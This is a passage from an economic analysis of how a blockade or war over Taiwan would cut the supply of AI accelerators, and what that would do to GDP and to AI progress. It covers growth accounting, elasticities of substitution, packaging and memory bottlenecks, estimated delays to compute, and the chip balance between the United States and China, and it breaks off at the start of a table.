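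Estimates of AI's contribution to growth also depend on which categories of investment are counted. In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, compares several definitions of technology investment for the second quarter of 2026. Under the broadest, which includes medical instruments and photocopiers, technology investment accounts for 50% of the past year's growth. Counting only computers and software lowers the share to 44%, and subtracting net imports lowers it to 36%. Knightley's own estimate is about a third.

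The disagreement was still unresolved in November 2026. Apollo's *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth* credited AI investment with about 1.3 percentage points of growth over three quarters. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), by the economist Menzie Chinn, found that AI investment added about as much to third-quarter growth as AI imports subtracted.

Furman's more recent work uses FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy, to estimate how much smaller the economy would be without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, data-centre spending exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment. The estimated effect on GDP is only 0.3%, before counting the rise in share prices. This estimate also accounts for the Fed raising interest rates in response to the extra demand, which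 holds back industries such as housing.

These results imply that US GDP would react weakly to a loss of accelerators, at least at first. The forecasting firm Capital Economics estimates that a 10% fall in AI spending would take about 0.1% off US growth, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth*. If the effect is proportional, a 60% fall would take off about 0.6%. That is about a tenth of the 6.6% that Bloomberg Economics expects the United States to lose in a war, but AI developers would be missing most of a year's new machines.

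### Servers as capital goods

A data centre uses up electricity as it runs, so electricity is an intermediate input. A server is a capital good because the owner buys it once and uses it for years. A data centre stops at once if it loses electricity, but if new servers stop arriving, it keeps running its old ones and cannot expand.

Input-output tables trace only the inputs that an industry uses up within the year, so a cloud company's inputs include its electricity, repairs and rented office space. Its servers appear under final demand, usually in a single column for investment by all industries. The table shows that somebody invested in computers, but not that cloud companies bought them or would be short of capacity without them.

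The five chip-using industries in Bloomberg's calculation do not include the companies that run data centres, so the calculation counts a missing server as lost output for the company that would have assembled it, not as lost computing.

Economists can partly fill the gap with a separate table of who makes and who buys capital goods. Vom Lehn and Winberry (2022) built one for 37 US industries in *The Investment Network, Sectoral Comovement, and the Changing U.S. Business Cycle*. Such a table would show that data-centre owners lose the servers, but a forecaster would still need to model how much less computing they could sell in later years.

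The later loss could be large. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of 72 advanced Nvidia chips costs about $4.5 million to install, including the building and cooling. It rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year and costs only about $0.2 million a year to run. At these rents, $100 billion of missing data-centre investment would mean well over $100 billion of lost sales for each year the machines would have run. The real loss would probably be smaller, because the rents are list prices and assume that customers use the whole rack all year. Higher rents on the remaining machines would also offset some of the lost sales, but would not replace the lost computing.

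How much of the loss appears in GDP depends on the buyer. A person's ChatGPT subscription counts as consumption. If OpenAI rents Amazon's servers to train a model, the cost can count as investment in research and development. But if a car maker buys AI services to run its factory, they are an intermediate input, and GDP changes only if the car maker produces more or less than it otherwise would. When a training run counts as investment, the accounts generally value it at what it cost, so a failed run adds as much to GDP as a breakthrough that cost the same.

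GDP is also "gross", meaning it does not subtract depreciation. AI servers depreciate quickly because newer chips make them uneconomic and heat can damage them. During a long blockade, some installed servers would fail with no replacements available, and GDP would reflect the loss only through their lost output.

### Hulten's theorem

Many economists would start with a simple rule for estimating what the loss of one industry does to the whole economy. Charles Hulten proved it in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs* (1978). In an efficient economy, a small change in an industry's productivity changes GDP by the size of the change times the industry's sales as a share of GDP:

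$$\frac{\Delta Y}{Y} \approx \frac{\text{sales of industry } i}{\text{GDP}} \times \frac{\Delta A_i}{A_i}$$

*A* is the industry's productivity, or how much it produces from given inputs. The rule uses sales rather than value added because a less productive industry also gets less out of the materials it buys. The industries' shares therefore add up to more than one. In 2007, US gross output was about 1.8 times GDP, so a 1% fall in productivity in every industry would have reduced GDP by about 1.8%.

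The rule works because companies keep buying an input until another dollar's worth adds only a dollar to their output. Losing the first few chips therefore reduces output by about what those chips cost, however vital chips are in general. Spending on AI chips and data centres is almost 1% of world output, so by this rule losing 60% of it would reduce world GDP by about 0.6%.

But the rule is exact only for tiny changes, because companies that lose chips drop their least valuable projects first. If they lose most of their chips, they also have to drop projects worth far more than the chips' old price.

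*The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) analyzes the effects of large shocks. When an input is hard to replace, a shortage raises its price so much that buyers spend more in total for less of it. As the shortage deepens, the input's share of the economy rises, and each further unit lost reduces output by more. Multiplying the shock by the average of the input's share before and after therefore approximates the loss better than using the initial share alone.

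During the oil shocks of the 1970s, crude oil rose from 1.8% of world GDP to 7.6%, while production fell about 13% below its trend. Hulten's rule multiplies that shortfall by oil's original share, which gives a loss of 0.2% of world GDP. Using the average of the two shares instead gives 0.6%, almost three times as much.

Computer prices rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026 after decades of decline, according to The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable*. The increase already reflects some scarcity, caused by strong demand while Taiwan's plants were running normally.

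### One shortage under different elasticities

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily producers can replace one input with another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs they use when the relative price changes by 1%. When it is zero, producers need the inputs in fixed proportions, like car bodies and engines.

A production function with a constant elasticity shows how much this matters:

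$$Y=\left[(1-s)\,L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+s\,N^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

*N* is the supply of chips, *L* is the supply of all other inputs, *s* is the share of chips in total costs before the shortage, and σ is the elasticity. *N* and *L* both start at 1, so output is also 1. The shortage then cuts *N* by 60%, to 0.4. If chips are 1% of costs and the elasticity is 0.5, both exponents are −1 and output falls to 1/(0.99 + 0.01 × 2.5) = 0.985, a loss of 1.5%.

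The table repeats the calculation for other elasticities, and for a producer that spends half its money on chips.

| Elasticity | Loss of output, chips 1% of costs | Loss of output, chips 50% of costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 33% | 57% |
| 0.2 | 7.7% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 43% |
| 1 | 0.9% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 33% |

The middle column resembles a whole economy, in which AI chips are a small part of total costs. There, the size of the loss depends almost entirely on the elasticity, and lowering it from 2 to 0.2 makes the loss about ten times as large. Bloomberg assumes that output falls in line with chip supply, which amounts to an elasticity of zero within the industries that use chips.

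The right-hand column is closer to a frontier AI developer, for which computing and skilled staff are the largest costs. The loss is at least a third at every elasticity in the table. Someone forecasting GDP could be wrong by a factor of ten for lack of a good estimate of the elasticity, while the same uncertainty would matter much less for AI. (The example cuts all of a developer's compute by 60%. A 60% cut in deliveries would do less damage at first, because the installed machines keep running.)

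The elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute in AI development is unknown. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In one version of their model, researchers can readily substitute for compute. In another, which allows for the growing size of frontier experiments, the two are complements, so extra researchers would help little without extra compute.

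Very low elasticities have strange implications if they last. At an elasticity of 0.2, with chips at 1% of costs, the price of chips in this example rises about 65-fold and chip owners collect 28% of all income. At that price, companies would presumably economize on chips in ways they would never consider now.

### The German gas debate

Economists argued over this point in 2022, when the German government had to decide whether to stop buying Russian natural gas. Russia supplied about half of Germany's gas when it invaded Ukraine. In *What if? The Economic Effects for Germany of a Stop of Energy Imports from Russia*, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2022) estimated that a sudden stop would reduce German GDP by 0.5% to 3%, assuming that Germany would still be short of about 30% of its gas after finding other supplies.

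In the formula above, the estimated loss depends heavily on the elasticity. If gas is 1% of the economy's costs and supply falls by 30%, the economy shrinks by 0.8% at an elasticity of 0.2, 2.3% at 0.1, 11% at 0.05, and 30% at zero. No statistical study can reliably distinguish 0.05 from 0.1 for a shortage larger than any in the data.

Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it irresponsible to rely on such models. Martin Brudermüller, the head of the chemical company BASF, warned that a gas cutoff could destroy the whole economy. Tom Krebs, an economist at the University of Mannheim, thought the loss could reach 12% of GDP. The critics argued that glass furnaces and chemical plants could not run without gas, and that closing them would stop production at one customer after another.

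Bachmann and colleagues replied that an economy is more flexible than any one of its factories. A plant that makes ammonia from gas may have no substitute for the gas, but its customers can import ammonia. They also pointed out that with an elasticity of zero, the price of gas would rise until its sellers took all national income and wages fell to zero, which nobody expected.

Russia cut gas deliveries in June 2022 and shut its main pipeline to Germany at the end of August. Germany used roughly a fifth less gas and had a mild downturn. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, concluded that the forecasts of catastrophe had been badly wrong. Output of energy-intensive goods fell sharply, but other industries largely kept producing.

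The outcome counts against assuming that output must fall in proportion to a missing input, although it was not a clean test. The debate had been about a cutoff in spring, but the cutoff came later, which gave Germany time to fill its gas stores. The winter was also warm, and the government spent heavily to protect households and companies.

AI chips are probably harder to replace than gas, at least in the first year. Germany could buy gas from Norway and liquefied gas from the United States at a high price, while a buyer of accelerators has no second source of comparable size. A household can save gas by turning down the heating, and an AI developer can save compute by dropping weak experiments, but the developer would also have to do without a planned several-fold increase in compute. The closest parallel to the German experience may be in how the remaining chips are allocated.

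### Who gets the remaining chips

Under a proportional rule, every buyer loses the same percentage of its chip supply. In a market, scarce chips tend to go to whoever pays most, and AI companies can pay a lot, so the rule can overstate the harm to them.

In a hypothetical year, the world makes 100 units of leading-edge chips, of which AI takes 20 and phones, laptops and other products take 80. A conflict removes 60 units. If everyone loses the same percentage, AI gets 8 of the remaining 40. If AI companies outbid everyone else, they get all 20 of their units, and the other buyers lose three quarters of theirs.

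The rents that Carpinelli and colleagues report suggest that AI companies could afford to bid very high. A rack that earns back its cost in about a year would still be profitable at several times the price if it ran for a few years and rents held up. Capital Economics expects the largest buyers, including Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, to spend about $800 billion in 2026.

Phone makers would also pay far more than usual for processors, though, because a processor accounts for a small part of an expensive phone's price and they cannot sell the phone without it. A plant cannot quickly switch from phone processors to AI accelerators, however much buyers offer, and extra logic dies would not increase accelerator output if memory or packaging is the part in short supply.

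The effects on GDP and on AI differ more when chips can go to the highest bidder. Phone and laptop makers would absorb most of the shortage, and GDP would fall with their output, while AI developers might lose comparatively little. The leading AI developers could probably outbid universities and start-ups, so frontier AI might lose less than AI as a whole.

### A lost year of output and a lost year of growth

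For most of the economy, the GDP lost in one year summarizes a temporary disruption reasonably well. If GDP falls 10% below its path for a year and then recovers fully, the total loss is about a tenth of a year's output, and later years are much as they would have been anyway.

Compute is harder to summarise this way because it grows so fast. Suppose the world's stock of compute would otherwise triple every year, and a conflict stops all deliveries for the first year. The effect on later years depends on whether chip companies keep expanding their capacity during that year. If they do, they can deliver what they had planned for the second year on schedule. If expansion also stops, they restart at the level planned for the first year and stay a year behind.

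| End of year | Stock without a conflict | Deliveries stop for a year, expansion continues | Deliveries and expansion both stop for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 (12 months behind) | 1 (12 months behind) |
| 2 | 9 | 7 (2.7 months behind) | 3 (12 months behind) |
| 3 | 27 | 25 (0.8 months behind) | 9 (12 months behind) |

If expansion continues, the lost deliveries are soon small compared with the new ones, and the delay almost disappears within two years of the restart. If expansion stops, the shortfall reaches 18 units by the end of the third year, twice the stock the world would then have. Damaged plants, missing equipment or cancelled investment would all move the outcome towards the right-hand column. First-year GDP would be nearly the same in both cases, differing mainly by what chip companies spent on new plants.

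## What supply-chain data show about the chips AI would lose

If Taiwan's chip exports stopped in 2026 or 2027, AI developers would probably lose more than 90% of their new accelerators for as long as the stoppage lasted. Bloomberg Economics assumes that a blockade would cut advanced electronics as a whole by only 60%. The cut to accelerators would be larger because nearly all of them go through a packaging process that TSMC runs almost entirely in Taiwan. The American plants meant to share that work will not open before 2028.

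### Taiwan's share of advanced chips

Published figures for Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips range from Bloomberg's 62% to Rhodium Group's 92%. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) gives about 90%, and Epoch AI uses a similar number for TSMC's share. They measure different things:

| Figure | Used by | What it measures | Date of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | Rhodium Group | Taiwan's share of capacity below 10 nanometres | 2019 |
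| About 90% | Stimson Center | Share of the most advanced logic chips, including those AI needs, physically made in Taiwan | 2026 |
| 85–95% | Epoch AI | TSMC's share of capacity at 5 nanometres and below, wherever the plants are | 2024–25 |
| 62% | Bloomberg Economics | Cutting-edge logic capacity the world would lose without Taiwan | 2024 |

The oldest figure, 92%, dates from 2019, when South Korea had all the remaining capacity below 10 nanometres. Samsung and Intel have since added plants that would count as advanced under a broad definition, which probably explains much of the gap between 92% and 62%. A narrower definition that excludes older processes raises Taiwan's share to about 90%.

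Epoch's figure covers all of TSMC, including its plant in Arizona, so Taiwan's own share must be slightly lower. Epoch uses a range because, it warns, the 90% that analysts often quote for TSMC may include 7 nanometre chips.

The share of AI accelerators that depends on Taiwan is higher than any of these figures. According to Domino Theory, a publication on Taiwanese affairs, TSMC makes AMD's recent AI chips, the last three generations of Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium 3, and Nvidia relies on Taiwan to make or package all of its chips. A Samsung plant in South Korea lowers Taiwan's share of world capacity, but it cannot make an Nvidia chip designed for TSMC's process.

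### How much of each component AI uses

Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's supply of logic dies, packaging and memory went to four designers of AI chips in 2025: Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. Epoch began with the number of chips each company sold, which it inferred mostly from revenue. It added chips that the companies had produced but not sold, including those that US export controls had stranded. It then used the size of each chip and the share of chips that fail in manufacturing to work out how many wafers and how much memory they had consumed. (A wafer is the silicon disc on which a plant makes dozens of dies at once.)

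Epoch also had to estimate the total supply of each part. For logic, it divided TSMC's revenue from a process by the price of a wafer, then by TSMC's share of world capacity. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned about $8 billion from 3 nanometre wafers. At $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers, and dividing by TSMC's 90% share gives about 445,000 for the world. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch relied on analysts' reports. It measured memory in dollars, using the memory makers' sales.

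Epoch's results for the chips produced in 2025 were:

| Component | World supply | Share used by the four designers |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers, 3–5 nanometres | 3.2–3.5 million | About 12% |
| CoWoS packaging | 580,000–625,000 wafers | Over 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory | About $32 billion | Over 90% |

The estimates rely on many guesses about prices, chip sizes and failure rates. For example, Epoch's count of TSMC's 3 nanometre wafers is 4% to 13% higher than the research firm SemiAnalysis's, depending on the quarter. But errors of that size are far too small to explain the gap between 12% and 90%. Epoch concludes that packaging and memory, not logic, were the main limits on accelerator production in 2025.

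Logic may have become scarcer since then. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* (early 2026) quotes TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, as saying that cloud companies had told him "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck". In the third quarter of 2026, high-performance computing brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue and smartphones 21%, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ*. High-performance computing includes ordinary PC and server processors, so the 68% is not comparable with Epoch's 12%. Still, AI's share of logic wafers has probably risen, leaving a smaller share that AI companies could take from other buyers.

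### What AI companies could buy elsewhere

In principle, plants outside Taiwan could have met most of AI companies' demand for leading-edge logic in 2025. The four designers used about 12% of the world's capacity, and companies other than TSMC owned about 10%. If Taiwan's plants had stopped and the four designers had bought all the remaining capacity, they would have had 10/12, or 83%, of the logic they actually used. If every buyer had instead taken the same percentage cut, the designers would have had only 10% of what they used. AI companies can pay high prices, so they could probably outbid phone makers for many of these wafers unless governments ordered plants to serve other buyers first.

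But a finished accelerator needs all three parts, so the scarcest one sets the limit:

$$A=\min(L,\;P,\;M)$$

Here *L*, *P* and *M* are the logic, packaging and memory available to AI companies, each as a share of what they need, and *A* is the share of accelerators they can finish. If they have 83% of the logic, all of the memory and 5% of the packaging, they can finish 5% of the accelerators.

AI companies could not solve this by outbidding other buyers, such as phone makers, because they already use over 90% of CoWoS capacity. The previous section's example, in which AI developers keep all their chips while other buyers absorb the shortage, could therefore apply to logic wafers but not to complete accelerators.

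TSMC has packaging plants in six parts of Taiwan, according to *量产与动工同月落地、十年长约锁定北美* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Spreading the plants out gives some protection against an earthquake or a single missile strike, but not against a blockade of the whole island.

Stocks of finished chips would reduce the loss for a while. In January 2026, Nvidia held finished goods that had cost it $8.8 billion to make, and another $8.8 billion of partly finished ones. Much of the partly finished stock was probably in Taiwan, where a blockade would trap it. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200 chips in stock at the end of 2025, probably intended for China. An H200 has the same peak 8-bit speed as an H100, so that stockpile had more computing power than SpaceXAI's entire fleet at the time. Nvidia may well have sold those chips by now, and strong demand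 makes a stockpile of that size unusual.

### Arizona

TSMC makes advanced chips in Phoenix, Arizona, and has pledged $265 billion to expand there. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Monica Chen, 2026) reports that the first plant there is increasing production of 4-nanometre chips and already contributes to profits. *Trump heads to Arizona next week for high-stakes expansion* (The Korea Times, 2026) lists Nvidia, Apple, AMD, Broadcom and Qualcomm among the site's customers, and reports that work on a fifth phase will begin on 4 December.

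These plants make wafers but do not yet turn them into accelerators. The Vanguard USA's *GlobalFoundries lands $2B TSMC interposer deal in New York*, citing the technology site The Register, reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips from Arizona still had to go to Taiwan for final assembly. During a blockade, the Arizona plant would keep producing dies but could not send them to Taiwan for packaging.

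Companies are building the missing steps in the United States, but most are at least a year away:

| Site | What it will do | Expected start |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first plant | 4 nanometre wafers | Already producing |
| TSMC Arizona, second plant | 3 nanometre wafers | Third quarter of 2027 |
| GlobalFoundries, New York | Interposers for CoWoS | First half of 2028 |
| Amkor, Arizona | Packaging for TSMC's customers | 2028 |
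| TSMC Arizona, packaging | Advanced packaging | 2029 |
| TSMC Texas, proposed | 2 nanometre wafers | 2031 |

An interposer is the layer of silicon under the processor and memory that carries signals between them. Tom's Hardware's *GlobalFoundries to produce silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the US* reports that the agreement with GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, covers only this layer. Someone still has to bond the processor and memory to it, mount the assembly on a base and test it.

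Amkor, an American packaging company, signed a ten-year agreement with TSMC in 2026 to expand this work in Arizona (Joseph Chen, *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*, 2026). But its plant may not be able to complete accelerators by itself. DQ India's *TSMC reportedly fast-tracks US packaging plants for 2H26 construction, 2028 production* cites press reports that TSMC would attach chips to the interposer wafer and Amkor would later mount them on the base. If the companies keep to that division, the United States will not have a complete CoWoS line until both companies' plants have opened. On the latest dates, that would be in 2029, though the headline of DQ India's report gives 2028 for TSMC's part too.

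TSMC's Arizona site could eventually supply many logic chips. The company expects it to produce tens of thousands of wafers a month. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used roughly 33,000 a month in 2025, an estimate based on 12% of Epoch's world total. But AI companies will need far more by the end of the decade, and they would have to compete with Apple and Qualcomm for Arizona's wafers. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes 2H27 3nm Mass Production at Arizona Fab 2* (2026) relays reports that customers have already booked all the output of TSMC's first four American plants.

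TSMC is also expanding faster in Taiwan than abroad. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks* reports that the company is working on 13 leading-edge and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six overseas. The Trump administration wants domestic plants to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips by the end of Trump's term. The Stimson Center thinks the United States will have to rely on Taiwan for most of its supply for some time.

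In an emergency, packaging would probably be quicker to expand than wafer production. TSMC raised its CoWoS capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to almost 40,000 a year later, whereas Wei says a new wafer plant takes two to three years to build. But TSMC relied on its own engineers and nearby suppliers for that expansion, and a blockade would cut most of them off.

### Samsung and Intel

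Besides TSMC, only Samsung and Intel have large leading-edge logic plants outside China. Neither could take over TSMC's orders quickly, because a chip designer has to adapt its design to each manufacturer's process, and getting a chip working on a new process takes years, according to Stratechery. Customers have avoided both companies because switching would require that work for a possibly worse process and a supplier with less experience serving outside designers.

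A blockade would remove the main reason for staying with TSMC, and designers would presumably start adapting their chips at once. But they would have few finished products in the first year, and they would have to share Intel's capacity with PC makers.

Intel may be more useful for packaging, because it already offers advanced packaging in the United States and could perhaps package some of the dies from Arizona. But accelerators are unusually large, and a design made for CoWoS would need changes. Wei said in October 2026 that he believed no other company could mass-produce packages as large as TSMC's biggest, according to Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026). He has an interest in saying so, but even a smaller package takes time to redesign and test.

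Stratechery argues that, regardless of any risk of war, AI companies should pay to make Samsung and Intel viable because TSMC has invested too cautiously to meet demand. The new plants would also insure against a blockade. Wei told investors that TSMC's 2026 spending would add almost nothing to output that year and only a little in 2027. Spending at Intel or Samsung would probably take about as long to produce results.

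### Korean memory

A war could threaten the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as well as Taiwanese logic and packaging. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most HBM. The third large producer, the American company Micron, had nearly $2 billion in HBM revenue in its quarter ending in August 2025, when Epoch AI estimates the world market was about $9.5 billion a quarter. The two Korean companies therefore supplied roughly four fifths of the market. Micron makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan.

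Bloomberg assumes that a war would reduce capacity at South Korea's ports but a blockade of Taiwan would not, so the country's memory plants would probably keep running in a blockade. Memory stacks are light enough to send by air, so the plants depend on the ports more for imported fuel and chemicals than for exports. South Korea imports almost all of its fuel, mostly by sea. A war could also disrupt the plants if the fighting reached South Korea, where the United States has military bases.

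Whether losing Korean memory would further reduce the supply of AI chips depends on how much packaging capacity is left. If packaging has fallen to 5% of what AI companies need, losing half the memory makes no difference, because the other half is enough for the 5% of accelerators they can still finish. Korean companies would probably build up a stock of unsold memory. The loss would matter once plants in Arizona could do the packaging, or once Taiwan's plants restarted. So the additional harm from a war, compared with a blockade in the same year, could be much greater in 2030 than in 2027.

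War would also affect chip plants elsewhere by disrupting their supply of raw materials. Chinese companies supply almost all of the world's gallium and germanium, two metals used in semiconductors, according to the Stimson Center. China's germanium exports to Taiwan already fell to zero between 2022 and 2024. The 2026 war in Iran showed that a distant conflict can also cause shortages. Qatar, which produces about a third of the world's helium, had to stop production, and chipmakers ran short of the gas, which they need for manufacturing.

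### How long AI would fall behind

The formula given earlier for the delay covered a conflict that lasted exactly a year. A more general version allows for any length *T*, measured in years:

$$\text{delay in months}=12\left(T-\frac{\ln\left(1+(g^{T}-1)(1-s)\right)}{\ln g}\right)$$

If compute would normally triple in a year (*g* = 3) and the conflict removes 90% of planned deliveries for that year (*s* = 0.9), the stock of compute grows by a factor of only 1.2. That leaves the world ten months behind where it would have been.

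The table uses both the stock's threefold growth in 2025 and the 2.5-fold rate it will approach if quarterly additions keep growing as they have since 2024. The numbers are illustrations, not forecasts, because nobody knows how long a conflict would last or exactly how many chips it would cut off.

| Length of cutoff | Share of new supply lost | Delay if compute triples each year | Delay if it grows 2.5-fold |
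|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 1.4 months | 1.4 months |
| 3 months | 90% | 2.7 months | 2.7 months |
| 1 year | 50% | 4.4 months | 4.7 months |
| 1 year | 90% | 10.0 months | 10.2 months |
| 2 years | 50% | 6.4 months | 7.1 months |
| 2 years | 90% | 17.6 months | 18.5 months |

The length of the cutoff and the share of supply lost matter far more than the growth rate. The component data suggest that a conflict beginning before 2028 would cut off 90% or more of supply. A loss of only half would require a lot of packaging outside Taiwan, or a blockade that let many chips through.

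The two-year figures are probably too low, because they are calculated as if the surviving plants keep expanding as planned. If half of the first year's deliveries survive and output then stays flat, a stock that was planned to triple each year grows from 1 to 2 in the first year and to 3 in the second, instead of reaching 9. Under the plan, the stock would have reached 3 after one year, so the delay is 12 months, compared with 6.4 months if the surviving plants keep expanding.

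The delay from a short cutoff would shrink over time. If a three-month conflict removed 90% of deliveries and production then returned to its original plan, the world would be only about one month behind by the end of the first year. The delay might be even shorter if Taiwan's plants kept working during the blockade and shipped their stockpile when it ended. But the plants need imported fuel and materials, so they might have to stop, and they would then need time to refill the production line. Epoch AI assumes about ten weeks pass between finishing a logic wafer and selling the accelerator, and making the wafer takes many more weeks.

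If physical damage made the cutoff outlast the fighting, the delay could exceed the length of the war by a year or more.

### From compute to capability

AI progress would continue even if compute were ten months behind, because researchers also find algorithms that achieve the same result with less computation, and developers can change how they use the chips they have.

Suppose the stock of chips triples every year, and better algorithms also triple what developers can do with each chip. Developers' effective compute, which combines the two, then grows ninefold a year. If a conflict removes 90% of deliveries for a year, the stock of chips grows by a factor of 1.2 and effective compute by a factor of 3.6. Without the conflict, effective compute would have grown that much in seven months, so the delay is five months, instead of the ten it would be if algorithms did not improve.

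This is optimistic because it assumes that a chip shortage would not slow the search for better algorithms, which also takes compute. The true delay in capability probably lies between the two figures.

Developers could also move chips from serving users (inference) to research. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025. If its fleet stopped growing and it moved half of its inference chips to research, its research compute would rise by 50%. At the normal growth rate of threefold a year, that increase would take about 4.4 months. Moving every inference chip would double research compute, equivalent to 7.6 months of normal growth, but would leave OpenAI with no products to sell.

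This can only happen once, and it costs revenue, although a company could raise prices while compute was scarce. The best-funded laboratories could also rent other companies' machines. They might therefore keep making progress for most of a year with few visible signs of trouble, while users faced higher prices and tighter limits. The harm to research would become clearer in the second year, once the laboratories had used up these options.

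### What forecasters say about war

AI forecasters have mostly left a Taiwan war out of their models or treated it as a result of the AI race. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that China might well attack for reasons unrelated to AI, before either government takes the prospect of human-level AI seriously. The essay notes that the forecasting group AI Futures Project did not mention a possible conflict in its overall forecasts. In another scenario it discusses, China does not blockade Taiwan until 2034, after American cyberattacks on Chinese AI projects.

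The essay accepts models that omit wars, as long as forecasters make the omission clear and say how likely a war is. When it was written, users of the prediction site Manifold put the chance of an invasion at about 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. The essay describes the 22% as perhaps a bit high. These markets probably do not count blockades, which could be just as bad for AI in the first year.

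If there were a 37% chance of an invasion before 2030, and an invasion delayed AI by ten months, the average delay to a milestone expected soon after 2030 would be almost four months. This average is a little misleading, because in most cases there would be no delay and in the rest it would be ten months. A forecaster who leaves out war may therefore have a reasonable central date but give too little weight to later dates.

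The essay cites two very different estimates of how long recovery might take. In one, other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. In the other, world microprocessor production would fall to "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years".

The 20-month estimate is plausible for how long a competitor might need to develop a comparable process, but AI developers also need large numbers of chips. TSMC announced its Arizona project in 2020, and its first plant there was still increasing production in 2026. Companies would work faster in an emergency, but they would also compete for chip-making machines from the same few suppliers. If deliveries stopped for 20 months and then restarted at a low level, the delay would keep growing after the first new chips arrived.

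The 15-year estimate is hard to reconcile with a blockade or a limited war. By Bloomberg's figures, the world would keep 38% of its cutting-edge chip capacity and 69% of its capacity for less advanced chips if it lost only Taiwan's production. Production could fall to the levels of the early 2000s only if the conflict also disabled plants in South Korea, Japan and the United States or cut them off from essential machines and materials. A nuclear war might do that, but Bloomberg's scenarios exclude nuclear war.

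In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders estimated a 0.4% chance that AI would be able to do almost all valuable human work cheaply by 2043. They multiplied the probabilities of ten required conditions, including a 70% chance of avoiding derailment by war, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

A 30% chance of derailment is a much stronger claim than a 30% chance of war. A conflict that delayed compute by one or two years would leave plenty of time before 2043, so a war would have to cause lasting destruction or a collapse in investment to derail AI for that long. Removing the war estimate would raise their overall probability only from 0.4% to about 0.6% (0.4% / 0.7). Their doubts about algorithms, robots and the cost of computing lower it far more.

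### The United States and China

A cutoff would reduce the US supply of new AI chips more than China's, but the United States would start with a large lead. Domino Theory reports that in 2025 China produced about 160,000 AI chips, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's most advanced processors, compared with about 4 million from American companies. This 25-to-1 ratio is much wider than the US lead of about 7 to 1 in compute installed since 2022. TSMC makes nearly all of the American companies' chips in Taiwan, so a cutoff would eliminate most of their production.

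The United States' lead over China in AI chips would shrink slowly at first. Chip companies had sold 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 14.4 million went to the United States and 2 million to China. If each of the 160,000 chips that China's plants made in 2025 was worth 2.5 H100s, they produced about 0.4 million H100-equivalents that year. If they produced the same amount the next year and the United States got no new chips, the lead would fall from about seven to one to six to one. To double China's stock in a year, its plants would have to produce five times as much as they did in 2025.

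Growth in Chinese production would matter more in a longer conflict. If output doubled each year for two years, China would add 2.4 million H100-equivalents and the American lead would fall to just over three to one. But China's chipmakers face serious obstacles to growing that fast. SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's AI chips, cannot buy the Dutch machines that TSMC uses for its most advanced processes, and it has a high failure rate when producing chips below 7 nanometres. Domino Theory cites an estimate that Huawei will not match Nvidia's H200, a 2024 chip, before late 2027.

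China would also lose chip imports. In January 2026, the US government changed its rules to allow H200 sales to China, up to half the volume sold in the United States. According to the LessWrong essay, the United States would probably end such sales in a war and do more to stop chip smuggling. China would then have to rely on domestic chips just as its chipmakers were losing materials from Taiwan.

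From 2029, the comparison with China would depend increasingly on how many accelerators the United States could make and package domestically. A complete production line in Arizona would let the American stock keep growing during a blockade, as long as memory still arrived from South Korea. If the line were not ready, or if cyberattacks or sabotage stopped it, China would have the larger domestic supply, although its chips would be worse.

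China would probably gain little by capturing TSMC's plants, because they rely on foreign machines, materials and software updates, and the engineers with the most valuable knowledge might flee or refuse to cooperate. According to the LessWrong essay, a negotiated settlement is a greater risk. China could end a blockade in return for access to Taiwanese chips or looser export controls, and an American government that did not care much about AI might consider that a small concession. If China received a quarter of the roughly 4 million chips that American companies supplied in 2025, it would get a million a year, about six times as many as it made itself.

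## What past disruptions did to output and to AI

No past disruption has removed most of the world's new AI accelerators at once, so there is no direct precedent for what a Taiwan war would do to AI. But past disruptions show that a shock can greatly affect either economic output or AI without much affecting the other. In 2020, world output fell about as far below forecasts as Bloomberg Economics expects it to fall in a blockade of Taiwan, yet AI developers carried on almost as normal. US limits on chip exports to China kept Chinese developers from buying much of the computing power they could otherwise have bought, with little visible effect on China's GDP.

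| Episode | Economic output | Chips and AI |
|---|---|---|
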